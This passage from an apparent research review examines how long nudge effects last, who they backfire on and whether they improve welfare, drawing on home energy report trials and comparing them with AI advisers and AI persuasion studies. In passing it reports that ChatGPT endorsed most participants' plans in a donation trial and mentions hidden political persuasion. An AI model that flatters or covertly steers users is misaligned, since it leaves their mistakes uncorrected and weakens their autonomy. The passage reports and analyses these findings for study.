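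About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, though the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 26%. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. A small effect could have gone undetected, since the results are consistent with the AI still leading the canvassers by up to 5 pence, compared with 14.7 pence originally.

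Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, but they analyzed it with the same statistical models as before. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a person, so selective dropout probably does not explain the difference between the two groups.

Ten months after one AI conversation, people had lost a far larger share of the effect than households lost in the year after two years of letters. The early letters are a fairer comparison, because households had not yet been receiving them for long. At the rate households backslid early on, the quarterly group's response to a letter would have disappeared in a little over three months. An AI conversation that still has some effect after ten months does rather well by that standard, although keeping a new opinion doesn't involve the discomfort of a colder living room.

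Two measurements cannot show when the loss happened. Opinions may have slipped back within days and then stopped changing, or drifted back over the whole period. An adviser that speaks to someone every week would need to make up nearly all of the loss in the first case and very little in the second.

Even a short-lived effect can be enough to change some decisions. The donors' money went to the charity whether or not they would have given again in the autumn. Someone who resigns on a chatbot's advice has left the job even if they change their mind a month later. When effects fade, this limits AI's influence on repeated behavior much more than on choices that are hard to reverse.

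### Four weeks of seeing a fitter self

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the after-effects of brief contact, while *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested daily contact. AI software put each participant's face onto videos of a fitter person exercising. Participants watched a 30-to-40-second clip before doing as many crunches as they could, and another before holding a wall-sit (a squat with the back against a wall) for as long as possible. The control group exercised without videos.

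In a first, one-week study, He and colleagues also tried encouragement in a clone of the participant's own voice. It had no reliable effect, and some people found it funny or distracting. They then tested the videos for four weeks with 31 people, 18 of whom had been in the first study.

By the fourth week, both the video group and the control group had improved on their first-day results, but the video group had improved more, by about 31 percentage points on wall-sits and 28 on crunches. That lead opened up in about the first two weeks, and afterward the two groups improved at roughly the same pace. The video group's interest in the exercises also peaked in the first week and then declined. One participant blamed the repetition and asked for small changes every week.

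He and colleagues conclude that people got used to the videos but had adopted the fitter self as their own standard. The results fit that explanation, but increased strength could also explain them. Two weeks of harder training make people stronger, and stronger people can do more crunches whatever they think of the video. Like equipment, strength lasts for a while without further motivation.

The videos also continued until the end of the study, so nobody knows whether the lead would have lasted without them. The control participants who stayed had enjoyed the exercises more at the start than those who left, which probably reduced the video group's lead. But only 15 people were still active at the end, too few to measure the lead precisely.

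### An adviser that someone consults every day

Daily use of a chatbot sounds like an extreme version of continued reports. The letters worked better with repetition, so one might expect the effects of an adviser to build up too. A simple model shows why this is hard to predict from a single conversation. If each contact adds an effect a, and a share r of the total survives until the next contact, the effect eventually settles at:

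a + ra + r²a + … = a / (1 − r)

If the 12.9-point effect in the opinion experiments faded by the same proportion each month, to 1.9 points after ten months, about 83% of it would survive each month. If every conversation also added the same 12.9 points, monthly conversations would eventually move opinion by about 74 points, and weekly ones by about 300, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be wrong. Perhaps later conversations add much less, or most of the fading happens early.

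The letters show that both a and r can change. The response to each new letter fell by more than 80% after the first four, while the accumulated saving became much more durable. Neither change was visible in the first few months. A five-week AI trial, like the one in the Beijing dormitories, ends before a quarterly letter program would send its second letter.

How long the change lasts also depends on what people talk about. Every home energy report is about the same few behaviors. Someone who asks a chatbot about sleep on Monday, a contract on Tuesday and a quarrel on Wednesday has received the equivalent of a first letter on each subject. To provide the kind of repetition that made the letters' effects last, the adviser would have to return to the same behavior, as an exercise coach does in a weekly check-in. Repeated contact alone is not enough. In the eight-week trial of hidden political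 persuasion by Velez and colleagues, repeated exposure had little effect on people's views, though they had not asked for the influence.

An adviser that is always available might also make habits less necessary. A person with diabetes could learn which foods raise their blood sugar, or could ask a chatbot before every meal. Both might eat equally well for years. If the chatbot became unavailable, the first person would probably keep eating well, but the second might have to learn which foods to avoid. A household is unlikely to depend on a quarterly letter like this, so the slow fading of the effect after two years of letters may be a poor guide to what happens when people lose an AI adviser.

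Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. The most informative trial would copy Allcott and Rogers's design. Researchers would recruit people who want help with one repeated behavior, such as taking a medicine or saving electricity, and randomly assign them to an adviser or a control group. After six months or a year, they would end the advice for a randomly chosen part of the adviser group. They would then use a meter or pharmacy records to measure the behavior every day for at least another year.

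Ending the advice would be harder than ending a mailing, because people could turn to another chatbot. The researchers could instead switch off only the check-ins and the adviser's memory of each person's plans, and record what other help people used. If the behavior then slipped within days, the adviser had been either reminding people or supplying know-how they lacked. A quiz on what people had learned could help show which. A slow decline over several years would mean that daily advice, like two years of letters, had produced a change that could persist without it.

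## Who changes, and who changes in the wrong direction

Feedback makes some people do worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from studies that told people how well they were doing at a task. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but it lowered performance in more than a third of the cases.

Small studies produce some negative results by chance. The 607 results come from 23,663 observations, or about 39 each, and a study of that size measures an effect with a standard error of roughly 0.32. If the true effect were always 0.41, about 10% of the results would be negative by chance. More than a third were negative, so feedback must have harmed performance in some settings.

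In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that news of failure and news of success differ in their average effects. In their explanation, feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and how to do it better, and helps less as it directs attention to the person. A violin student who learns that one note was flat can correct it, but a student who learns that they came eighth in the class may spend the next lesson wondering whether they have any talent. The student who came first may be just as distracted.

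A home energy report contains both kinds of feedback. It gives tips for saving energy and shows the household where it stands relative to its neighbors. Most research on bad responses to the reports is about the neighbor comparison, especially its effect on households that already use less than their neighbors.

### Low users in San Marcos

The best-known example comes from the San Marcos experiment that inspired Opower. Schultz and colleagues read the electricity meters of 290 homes and hung two messages on each door, a week apart. Every message gave the home's recent use, the neighborhood average for the same period, and some tips. For a random half of the homes, the researcher also drew a happy face if the home had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more. The table shows average daily use in kWh before the first message and in the week after it.

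| Use before the messages | Comparison only | Comparison and face |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 10.38 → 11.27 (+0.89) | 10.34 → 10.58 (+0.24) |
| Above average | 21.47 → 20.25 (−1.22) | 20.63 → 18.91 (−1.72) |

Heavy users cut back whether or not the comparison came with a face. Low users who saw only the comparison increased their use by 0.89 kWh a day, or almost 9%. Schultz and colleagues call this a boomerang effect, meaning a change opposite to the one intended. Among low users whose message also had a smiling face, the increase was small enough to be chance. Across all homes that got only the comparison, the increases and cuts nearly canceled out, leaving an average cut of 0.05 kWh a day, compared with 0.62 kWh in homes that also got a face.

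Every home in the experiment got a message, so nobody knows what the low users would have done without one. Some of them would probably have used more anyway. When researchers measure something twice, people with an extreme first result tend to be closer to the average the second time. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) describes this effect as a common source of false conclusions. A family that was away for a few days during the first readings would look like a low user, and its use would rise when it came home.

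The size of this effect depends on r, the correlation between the two readings:

expected change = (1 − r) × (average − first reading)

The average home in San Marcos used about 15.03 kWh a day. If the correlation between a home's earlier and later readings were 0.81, which is plausible for readings so close together, low users' daily use would rise by 0.88 kWh and heavy users' would fall by 1.22 kWh even if nobody read the messages. Use in the homes that got only the comparison changed by almost exactly these amounts.

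Regression to the mean cannot explain a difference between the two randomly assigned halves, because it would affect both. Low users who saw only the comparison increased their use by 0.65 kWh more than those who also got a smiling face. The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. At the next reading, three weeks after the second message, the difference was 0.88 kWh with a standard error of about 0.43, which just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

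The face therefore probably affected low users. But without an untreated group, we cannot tell whether the comparison raised their use or the smile held it down.

### Low users in the large trials

Opower's trials sent letters to far more homes and included untreated control groups. In the twelve early programs, Allcott found that the tenth of households with the highest previous use cut it by 6.3%. The lowest tenth did not increase their use on average; they cut it by 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

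The difference is even larger in kilowatt-hours, because heavy users have higher consumption to begin with. If homes in the top tenth use 60 kWh a day, twice the average, a 6.3% cut saves 3.8 kWh. With an average saving of 0.6 kWh across all homes, the top tenth would account for nearly two thirds of the total savings.

Households that already used little electricity may not have increased their use after receiving Opower's letters because the letters praised them with smiley faces and ratings such as "Great". Allcott tested this by comparing households just above and just below the cutoff between two ratings, which used almost the same amount of electricity and differed mainly in their rating. If praise kept low users from using more, those who narrowly earned the better rating should have used less afterward than those who narrowly missed it, but the rating made no significant difference.

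This is weaker evidence against approval messages than it seems. It shows that moving up one rating has little effect, but every low user who got the neighbor comparison in these programs also got some approval. The San Marcos study is still the more direct test of the smiley face, though it was much smaller.

### Looking for a boomerang elsewhere

*Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Byrne, La Nauze and Martin, 2018) reports an Australian field experiment that supports the boomerang effect. The researchers gave households frequent personal feedback and comparisons with their peers, and also found out what households had believed about their own use beforehand. Low users tended to overestimate their use relative to others, and heavy users tended to underestimate it. After the feedback, both low users and people who had overestimated their relative use consumed more. Because of these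 increases, Byrne and colleagues warn that adding approval messages to such comparisons does not guarantee a good result.

An Austrian trial seemed to show the same thing more strongly. Between 2013 and 2016, it involved about 22,000 customers of a green electricity supplier and emailed treated households reports comparing their electricity use with the average in their postal code. An early analysis found that households below the average increased their use by 0.453 kWh a day, or about 5%, while those above it cut theirs by 0.598 kWh, or about 6.5%. The average effect was close to zero.

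These figures show how an average can hide two groups. If a share p of the households are below the local average, then:

average change = p × 0.453 − (1 − p) × 0.598

With p at 60%, use rises by 0.03 kWh a day, about the same as the trial's overall estimate of 0.036. A share of 60% is realistic because a few very heavy users raise the average and leave most homes below it, as in San Marcos, where 56% were below. On these numbers, the emails would have raised or lowered each household's use by about half a kilowatt-hour a day, nearly as much as the US letters did, without saving any electricity overall.

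However, a later analysis of what appears to be the same trial, *Electronic Home Energy Reports among Eco-customers*, did not reproduce this result. It covered about 9,000 households and accounted for how far each was from the local average, not only whether it was above or below. It found no significant change in electricity use, either on average or when the effect could differ between households. A smaller sample can miss a real effect, but the evidence for a boomerang is weak if it disappears when researchers change the sample and the model.

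Opposite changes in low and heavy users, like those in the first Austrian results, also need checking for regression to the mean, even in a trial with a control group. The analysis has to compare low users who got the emails with low users who did not. If the comparison group mixes low and heavy users, low users will seem to have increased their use and heavy users to have cut theirs, even if the emails had no effect.

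The largest study's predictions changed in a similar way between draft and publication. Eversource, the biggest electric utility in New England, sent Opower reports in a series of randomized trials that covered 902,581 customers. In a draft of *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, Knittel and Stolper (2020) predicted effects ranging from a cut of 30 kWh a month to an increase of 10 kWh. The households with predicted increases seemed to be those whose reports compared them favorably with their neighbors, which they called "suggestive evidence" of a boomerang. But the published version (Knittel and Stolper 2025) predicts cuts for everyone, from about 1 to 33 kWh a month.

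Both versions use a causal forest. This method takes a random sample of households and splits it in two by a single characteristic, such as previous electricity use, choosing the split that best separates households with large effects from those with small ones. It keeps splitting the resulting groups until they become too small. The published study uses half of each sample to choose the splits and the other half to measure the effects, because otherwise a chance difference that led to a split would also look like a real effect. The computer repeats this 10,000 times with different samples. It then predicts the effect on a household by comparing treated and control homes that often end up in the same group as that household.

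The increases may have disappeared because the published study modeled the change in each home's electricity use from the year before, whereas the draft modeled how much each home used after the letters began. Homes differ far more in how much they use than in how much their use changes, so modeling the change removes a lot of noise and makes the later result more credible.

The predictions still do not show that every household cut its use, because each is an average for similar homes, some of which may have used more. They also cover only the 247,394 customers with suitable data, and Opower had chosen heavy users for these programs. The 20% of households with the smallest predicted cuts had previously used an average of 783 kWh a month, or about 26 kWh a day, which is two and a half times as much as the low users in San Marcos.

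On the other hand, those households used about 150 kWh a month less than expected for similar homes nearby, so many of them must have received favorable comparisons. As a group, they did not respond by using more. The study is good evidence that favorable comparisons do little harm among fairly heavy users, but much weaker evidence about people who use very little.

Together, the trials suggest that most low users barely react to a neighbor comparison. Some probably do increase their use, as Byrne and colleagues found, but the effect is smaller and less reliable than the San Marcos experiment made it seem.

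### Why people would use more

There are three main explanations for a boomerang effect, and they predict increases among different people.

Schultz and colleagues think people want to be normal, so a comparison pulls everyone toward the average, including people who were doing better than average. They developed the idea partly to explain the mixed results of campaigns against student drinking. By 2002, nearly half of 746 US colleges in a survey had adopted campaigns that told students how little their peers really drank. Such a campaign should help students who overestimate their peers' drinking. But between a fifth and nearly half of students, depending on the study, underestimate it, and a student who doesn't drink may learn that abstaining is unusual. Drinking increased after some campaigns.

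If this explanation is right, the households furthest below the average should increase their use most. An approval message should reduce that increase, because it tells these households that using less than average is good.

Good news may also make people feel entitled to relax. A customer of a green electricity supplier who learns that they use less than their neighbors may decide they have already done enough for the environment. Psychologists call this licensing. It should be strongest among people who see saving energy as a moral matter, and praise should make it worse. The smile in San Marcos seems to have done the opposite, which counts against licensing there. But those households had not chosen a green supplier, so the result may not apply to people who had.

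A simpler explanation is that people correct a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks they use more electricity than most people may go without air conditioning on hot afternoons, then turn it on when they learn they use less. If this explanation is right, feedback should affect only people whose beliefs were wrong, whether or not they care about being normal or virtuous.

The Australian results fit this explanation best, because people who had overestimated their relative use went on to use more. But correcting beliefs cannot be the full explanation. Low and heavy users were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions, so their use should have changed by similar amounts in opposite directions, but their responses were asymmetric.

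The distinction matters for deciding whether anything went wrong. All three cases are bad for a utility that wants to save energy, but a household that turns on the air conditioning after learning the truth may be making a better-informed choice.

### Politics

Heavy users can also increase their use after feedback. *Energy Conservation "Nudges" and Environmentalist Ideology* (Costa and Kahn, 2013) found that politically liberal households cut their electricity use two to four times as much as conservative ones after getting Opower's reports. Schultz and colleagues, looking back on their own experiment, point to one group in Costa and Kahn's study whose use increased. These households were conservative, used more electricity than their neighbors, and neither donated to environmental organizations nor paid extra for renewable energy.

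None of the three explanations above fits this group. These households learned that they used more energy than their neighbors, so moving toward the average would have meant using less, and they had no good news to make them relax. Schultz and colleagues suggest that these households associated saving energy with people they did not want to resemble. Someone who sees conservation as a cause for environmentalists might respond to a letter criticizing their energy use by leaving the lights on.

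This finding may be due to chance, because the group is defined by four characteristics, and researchers who look at many combinations will find some groups that seem to backfire by chance. Randomly assigning the letters also doesn't establish that politics caused the difference, since conservative and liberal households may live in different kinds of homes, with different opportunities to save.

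The New England data also show little sign that environmental attitudes matter. The data company Experian had scored households from 1 to 4 for "green awareness". The average score was 2.21 among the fifth of households with the largest predicted cuts in electricity use and 2.17 among the fifth with the smallest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Green awareness is not the same as party politics, but if identity strongly influenced how households responded to the letters, the gap would probably be larger. Previous electricity use predicted the response far better.

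### What utilities can do about low users

An approval message is the cheapest remedy, since the only expense is printing it. The San Marcos results give some reason to think it helps, and nothing in Allcott's results suggests that it does harm. But at best it stops low users from increasing their use, without getting them to save more.

Financial rewards may change behavior more than feedback alone. *Harnessing Policy Complementarities to Conserve Energy* (List, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial run with Opower on nearly 200,000 households in the US Northeast. One group got ordinary reports, another got reports and an invitation to join a rewards program, and a control group got neither. Members earned a point for each kWh they saved compared with the same month of the previous year, adjusted for weather. A point was worth about one cent in gift cards or charitable donations,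 on top of the roughly seven cents the household saved on its bill.

The reports cut electricity use by about 1.3%, mostly among heavy users, as in other trials. Inviting people to join the rewards program increased the saving by about a fifth. Low users were especially likely to join, and the rewards' effect differed less between low and heavy users than the reports' effect did. List and colleagues estimate that households that joined because of the invitation cut their use by an extra 5%. If so, only about one household in twenty joined because of it (0.2 × 1.3% / 5%), which makes the 5% estimate uncertain.

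A utility can also stop sending reports to people who don't respond. In New England, a year of reports costs about $7 per household, and Knittel and Stolper value each kWh saved at 6.5 cents, including the environmental benefit. The average household saves 9 kWh a month:

9 kWh × 12 months × $0.065 = $7.02 a year

That barely covers the cost. Saving 33 kWh a month is worth about $26 a year, and saving 1 kWh a month is worth 78 cents. Knittel and Stolper therefore tested what would happen if the utility mailed only households whose predicted benefit, including what they would be willing to pay for the reports, exceeded the cost.

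The researchers used half of the households to make the predictions and the other half to test them. Opower had sent reports to 102,853 of the 123,698 households in the test half, but the causal forest selected only 66,256. The net benefit per household rose from $0.58 to $2.79 a year. When the researchers used programs that began in 2014 to choose households in later ones, as a utility would have to, the net benefit was still about three times as high as under Opower's selection.

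A much simpler rule, which predicted each household's response from its previous electricity use alone, worked nearly as well. The forest did only 9 to 10% better, a difference that could be due to chance. More complicated formulas that used all the household's characteristics often did worse because they fit chance patterns in the earlier data. A utility can therefore tell fairly well in advance which households will save a lot in response to energy reports, but nobody has shown that it can identify the ones that will use more.

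### Uneven effects of AI advice

An AI adviser in Kenya had an effect that looks much like a boomerang. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners. Some got a mentor on WhatsApp that used GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's, and the control group got a standard business guide. The trial found no average effect on business performance. But performance rose among owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial and fell among those whose businesses had been doing badly. Early versions of the paper put the gain at 15 to 20% and the loss at 8 to 10%.

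The arithmetic is the same as in the first Austrian analysis, regardless of why people changed. If half the owners gained 15% and half lost 8%, the average gain would be 3.5%, which is hard to detect among 640 small businesses whose profits vary widely.

The Kenyan result only resembles a boomerang effect. Schultz and colleagues' explanation requires people to learn how they compare with others, but the Kenyan mentor gave business advice rather than a ranking. The owners who did worse had also already been struggling, whereas the classic boomerang affects people who are doing well. A more likely explanation is that business advice takes judgment to use. Cutting prices might bring in customers for a shop with healthy margins but ruin one that barely covers its costs, and the owner has to know which applies.

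An AI tutor in Sierra Leone also helped some students more than others, but the trial gives no reason to think it harmed anyone. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained most. If weaker students also learned more than they would have without the tutor, everyone benefited even though the gap between the two groups widened.

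People's starting point helped predict how much they gained in both the energy trials and the two AI trials, but in opposite directions. Energy reports work best on households that use the most electricity, which are doing worst by the reports' standard, and feedback to doctors also achieves more where performance is poor. The AI mentor and tutor, by contrast, did most for people who were already doing well.

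The difference may depend on how much skill people need to follow the advice. Anyone can turn off a light, and a heavy user has more lights to turn off. Solving an equation or pricing a product takes skill, and people who already have some can do more with help. If so, an AI energy coach would probably affect heavy users most, as the letters do, while an AI business mentor would help capable owners more. Two trials are too few to establish this. A newer model might also give struggling owners better advice, or gather enough information about their business to avoid harmful suggestions, so the Kenyan losses may not recur.

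A chatbot's comparison of its user with other people could still cause a real boomerang. Someone who has four drinks a week might ask whether that is a lot, learn that many people drink more, and start having six. This could happen more often with chatbots than with letters, because a utility sends its comparison to everyone, while the people who ask a chatbot whether their drinking is normal are likely to be worried about it. Many of them will have overestimated how much they drink compared with others, and they are the kind of people who consumed more in the Australian experiment. None of the AI trials described so far has tested this.

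Praise is a more speculative risk. ChatGPT endorsed most participants' plans in the donation trial by Maier, Wong and colleagues. Praise could distract people from the task, according to Kluger and DeNisi's theory, or make them feel they had done enough, an effect called licensing. But the smiley face in the San Marcos trial seems to have helped, so we shouldn't assume that a chatbot's compliments do harm.

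Letters and chatbots also call for different remedies. A utility can leave a household off its mailing list, but an AI adviser that refuses to answer struggling business owners would fail the people who may need help most. It could instead leave out a comparison that might encourage someone to drink more, or ask a shop owner about costs before suggesting a price cut. Its developer would need to know what happened to users afterward to find out whether such changes work, but it has no equivalent of the meter readings that show a utility how much electricity each household uses.

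## Whether the people steered are better off

A change in behavior doesn't necessarily make people better off. A family that turns down the thermostat because a letter suggested it saves money, but its home is colder and someone has to remember to do it every evening. The letter itself may have been interesting, dull or insulting. The family is better off only if the money is worth more to it than the lost warmth, the effort and any guilt. A gas meter records the drop in gas use but not what the family gave up to achieve it.

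Regulators usually compare only the value of the energy saved with the cost of the program, which leaves out the effort households make to save it. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, estimated how much this overstates the benefit. They asked households that had received home energy reports for one winter how much they would pay to receive them for another.

### The same saving for three different reasons

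Allcott and Kessler start with a simple model of what a letter does to a household:

change in welfare = money saved − value of the energy given up + change in feelings

The last term covers guilt, pride, and any pleasure or annoyance at the letter itself. Suppose a household burns 100 units of gas at $1 each, and a letter leads it to burn 90. It saves $10, but its welfare could change in very different ways:

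| Why the household cuts back | Money saved | Value of gas given up | Feelings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It notices that it was wasting heat | +$10 | −$9 | $0 | +$1 |
| It feels guilty about the gas it burns | +$10 | −$11 | −$18 | −$19 |
| It feels proud of the gas it saves | +$10 | −$11 | +$4 | +$3 |

The first household had been heating empty rooms without thinking about the cost. Its last ten units were worth only 80 cents to $1 each, so it gains a little by giving them up. The second household had made no mistake. Its last ten units were worth $1 to $1.20 each, and it gives them up only because the letter makes it feel 20 cents' worth of guilt about every unit it uses, including the 90 it still uses. The third household feels 20 cents' worth of pride for every unit it stays below 110.

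A trial that measured only metered use would find the same 10% cut in all three homes. A tax of 20 cents a unit would hurt the second household as much as the guilt does, but it would also raise $18 for the government to spend, which guilt does not.

### What households would pay for another winter of letters

The experiment took place at Central Hudson, a utility in upstate New York. Opower randomly chose half of 19,929 gas customers to receive up to four reports in the winter of 2014 to 2015. When the winter ended, the utility surveyed the recipients by mail and phone. The mail survey asked them to make seven choices, such as:

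- four more reports and a $9 check, or a $10 check and no reports
- four more reports and a $10 check, or a $9 check and no reports

Someone who picks the reports in the first choice gives up $1 to get them, so their willingness to pay is at least $1. Someone who picks the $9 check in the second choice gives up $1 to avoid the reports, so their willingness to pay is −$1 or lower. Allcott and Kessler used different amounts in the other choices to place each household in one of eight ranges, from −$9 or less to $9 or more.

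A lottery picked one of the seven questions for each household, and the utility sent whatever the household had chosen on that question, so people had no reason to exaggerate. But the first question, a choice between the reports plus $10 and a $1 check, had a 98.6% chance of being picked, because Central Hudson had to keep mailing most households to meet a state target for saving energy.

On average, households would pay about $2.80 for another winter of reports. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, one in five would pay at least $9, while 34% preferred no reports even if they were free. Most of that 34% would have given up less than $1 to avoid them, but about 15% of all respondents would have given up at least $1, and 6% at least $9. Only 16 of the roughly 10,000 recipients had asked the utility to stop, so counting cancellations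 would have missed nearly everyone who preferred not to get the reports.

### Two ways to add up the benefits

The usual method counts a household's entire bill saving as its gain. Allcott and Kessler instead use the household's willingness to pay, which should already reflect the lower bill, effort, comfort and feelings. The table shows both calculations per household for the second winter. They use the final figures in Allcott and Kessler's appendix and their estimate that each hundred cubic feet of gas causes 41 cents of environmental damage.

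| | Counting the bill saving | Counting willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the household | $4.91 | $2.81 |
| Pollution avoided | +$2.71 | +$2.71 |
| Revenue the utility loses | −$2.53 | −$2.53 |
| Cost of the program | −$2.22 | −$2.22 |
| Total | $2.87 | $0.77 |

Central Hudson charges more for gas than it pays for it, and the difference covers fixed costs such as maintenance and meter reading. When customers burn less gas, the utility loses some of that revenue but its fixed costs stay the same, so it eventually raises its prices to cover them. Other customers therefore pay for part of what a household saves.

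Pollution and lost revenue nearly cancel out, so the simplest version of the usual calculation, savings minus program cost, gives almost the same answer ($4.91 − $2.22 = $2.69). Replacing the bill saving with willingness to pay lowers the estimated gain by $2.10, which is the net cost to the household of the effort, the discomfort, any purchases and the letter itself. The reports still do some good, but the usual method overstates the gain by a factor of 3.7.

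Allcott and Kessler also estimated the gain from a typical four-year electricity program at $197 per household if households' costs are ignored and $97 if they are counted. Across all the energy that Opower's programs had saved by January 2017, ignoring those costs would overstate the gain by $620 million. Allcott and Kessler call this calculation speculative because it assumes that households everywhere keep 57 cents of benefit from each dollar they save, as households did in one gas program in New York.

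Even the 77-cent gain is uncertain, because nobody knows how far above $9 the most enthusiastic households value the reports, or how far below −$9 the most hostile do. If these two groups averaged $12 and −$12, the mean value would fall to $2.34 and the gain to 30 cents. Also, only about a quarter of the households answered the survey. If the reports were worth nothing to the rest, the mean would be 60 cents and the program would lose $1.44 per household. Allcott and Kessler consider that assumption too pessimistic, since people who answered the phone only after many attempts valued the reports about as much as those who answered at once.

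### Can people be wrong about what the letters are worth?

This method assumes that people know what the reports do for them. One might object that nudges exist because people make mistakes, so people may also be wrong about the price they put on a nudge.

Allcott and Kessler reply that these households had already received the reports for a winter. The households' answers also made sense. Only 2% of mail surveys were complete but contained contradictory answers, and people who found the reports useful or inspiring would pay more for them. When a household returned two surveys, its answers were usually close to each other.

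Households tended to overestimate how much money the reports saved them, so they would probably pay more for the reports than they are worth. If so, the true gain is below 77 cents and the usual method is even further off, which supports the paper's conclusion but makes the program look worse. If households would pay over 38% more than the reports are worth, the gain disappears.

Allcott and Kessler also considered whether some people undervalue the reports because they would rather not know how much energy they use. If so, people unpleasantly surprised by their first report should have offered less for further reports, but they offered about the same.

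The reply works less well for habits that people misjudge in themselves. A smoker who is sure they can quit at any time would pay nothing for help, even if it would add years to their life. Allcott and Kessler accept that their method fails for people who don't recognize their own lack of self-control. The method is therefore better suited to letters about gas use than to a coach for gambling or drinking.

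Being asked to choose can also distort the answer. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) point out in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that it is hard to infer welfare from choices when choosing itself makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious. For example, someone might give up $1 to receive a letter on saving energy because they would feel guilty refusing it. They would be paying to avoid guilt that the survey created, and might have been just as happy if they had never been offered the letter.

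These objections show that willingness to pay is an imperfect measure, but they do not justify the usual method, which gives no weight to effort and discomfort.

### Who pays for the pride

Feelings can be a large part of what a nudge does to people. In the phone survey at Central Hudson, 39% of those who answered the question expected that more reports would not reduce their gas use. Yet the amounts they said the reports were worth to them varied as widely as everyone else's, from −$9 or less to $9 or more. They must have been valuing something other than savings, such as interest in the comparison or irritation at it.

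About 57% of people felt neither inspired nor pressured, and 63% felt neither proud nor guilty. Good feelings were more common than bad ones, but heavy users were more likely than others to feel pressured or guilty. Households whose survey reminded them that the reports compare neighbors would pay 69 cents less for the reports, though that difference could be due to chance. Nearly half said they would like the reports less without the comparison, and 11% said they would like them more.

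In experiments on exercise and charitable behavior, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, measured the monetary value people placed on having others see how well they had done, or on preventing it. Public recognition led people to do more in every experiment, but while high performers gained a lot from the attention, low performers lost a lot. *Replication Report* later reproduced the results of the charity experiment, which used students and online participants, and found them robust.

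An average of everyone's feelings could hide these losses. They fall on people who were already doing badly, who may be the ones an exercise program is most meant to help.

Home energy reports should cause less shame than the experiments by Butera and colleagues, because only the household sees its report. A private chat with an AI adviser has no audience either. An employer that used an AI coach to publish a weekly ranking of its staff's step counts would be much closer to those experiments.

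### When a nudge moves the wrong people

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) show in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* that a nudge could make people worse off even if it reduces a behavior they overdo on average, takes no effort and causes no unpleasant feelings. Whether it helps depends on whether it changes the behavior of the people who are overdoing it.

Let bᵢ be the amount by which person i overvalues a product. Someone who would pay $3 for a bottle of soda that is really worth $2 to them has a b of $1. In the simplest version of the theory, the harm from the mistake grows with its square, because a bigger mistake leads to more unwanted purchases and also makes each one more costly. The average harm is therefore proportional to:

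average of bᵢ² = (average of bᵢ)² + variance of bᵢ

Suppose Ann overvalues soda by $1.50 and Ben by 50 cents. The average of the squares is (2.25 + 0.25) / 2, or 1.25. A warning label then lowers what one of them would pay by $1.50 and has no effect on the other:

| | Ann's mistake | Ben's mistake | Average of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | $1.50 | $0.50 | 1.25 |
| Label affects only Ann | $0.00 | $0.50 | 0.125 |
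| Label affects only Ben | $1.50 | −$1.00 | 1.625 |

If Ann and Ben respond equally to a change in what soda seems worth to them, the label reduces total purchases by the same amount whichever of them it affects. But it removes nine tenths of the harm if it affects Ann, and adds to the harm if it affects Ben, who now avoids a drink he would have enjoyed. The second outcome is quite plausible, since people who already worry about their health may be the ones who read labels.

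Allcott and colleagues found that labels reduced purchases of sugary drinks and of cars with poor fuel economy, but may have lowered welfare because they increased the variance of people's mistakes. If a tax already corrects the average mistake, the labels' average effect is irrelevant to welfare, and they can raise it only by reducing that variance.

An AI adviser could do better than a label by trying to persuade Ann and leaving Ben alone, but it would have to work out which of them was making a mistake. The Kenyan business mentor is a warning, because its advice seems to have hurt the owners who were already struggling. An adviser that mostly agrees with its users, as ChatGPT did in the donation trial, would leave both Ann's mistake and Ben's unchanged.

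### Who chose the goal

Households did not ask to use less energy. The goal comes largely from state savings requirements, which exist in 33 states, according to Knittel and Stolper. Utilities may also hope that the reports will please their customers. Before the researchers arrived, Central Hudson had planned its program to help meet New York's target.

A state can have good reasons to set such a goal, because other people breathe the pollution. At Central Hudson, however, those reasons were weak. The markup on gas was already nearly as large as the damage from burning it, so customers were paying close to the full cost of their gas. Leaving out the households' own valuation, the program loses money for everyone else:

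$2.71 − $2.53 − $2.22 = −$2.04 per household

The program was therefore worth running only because many recipients liked the reports, but this conclusion depends on the price of carbon. Allcott and Kessler valued the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $40. At $80, the pollution avoided would be worth about $5.12, and the −$2.04 would become a gain of 37 cents. The reports would then benefit society even if the average recipient did not care about them. A regulator could defend sending them to people who would rather not get them, though a positive total would not show that this is fair to those people.

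People who consult an AI adviser usually choose the goal themselves, such as sleeping better, and no regulator has to show that a third party gains. Their choice removes one reason to doubt that steering helps them, but several other reasons remain.

People often want things that conflict. A person who asks for help losing weight also wants to enjoy dinner with friends, and an adviser that pursues only the stated goal could make them thinner but less happy. The adviser would repeat the regulators' error if it counted the weight lost without considering what it took to lose it.

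The organization that provides the adviser may add goals of its own. If a utility puts a chatbot on its website to meet the same state target, the chatbot still serves the state's goal, in a friendlier form. An employer might offer a health coach partly to reduce sick leave. Such goals are a less serious problem than hidden commercial ones, because they can fit the user's own goals, as when a customer wants a lower bill, and the user may know about them.

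### Are users of AI advice better off?

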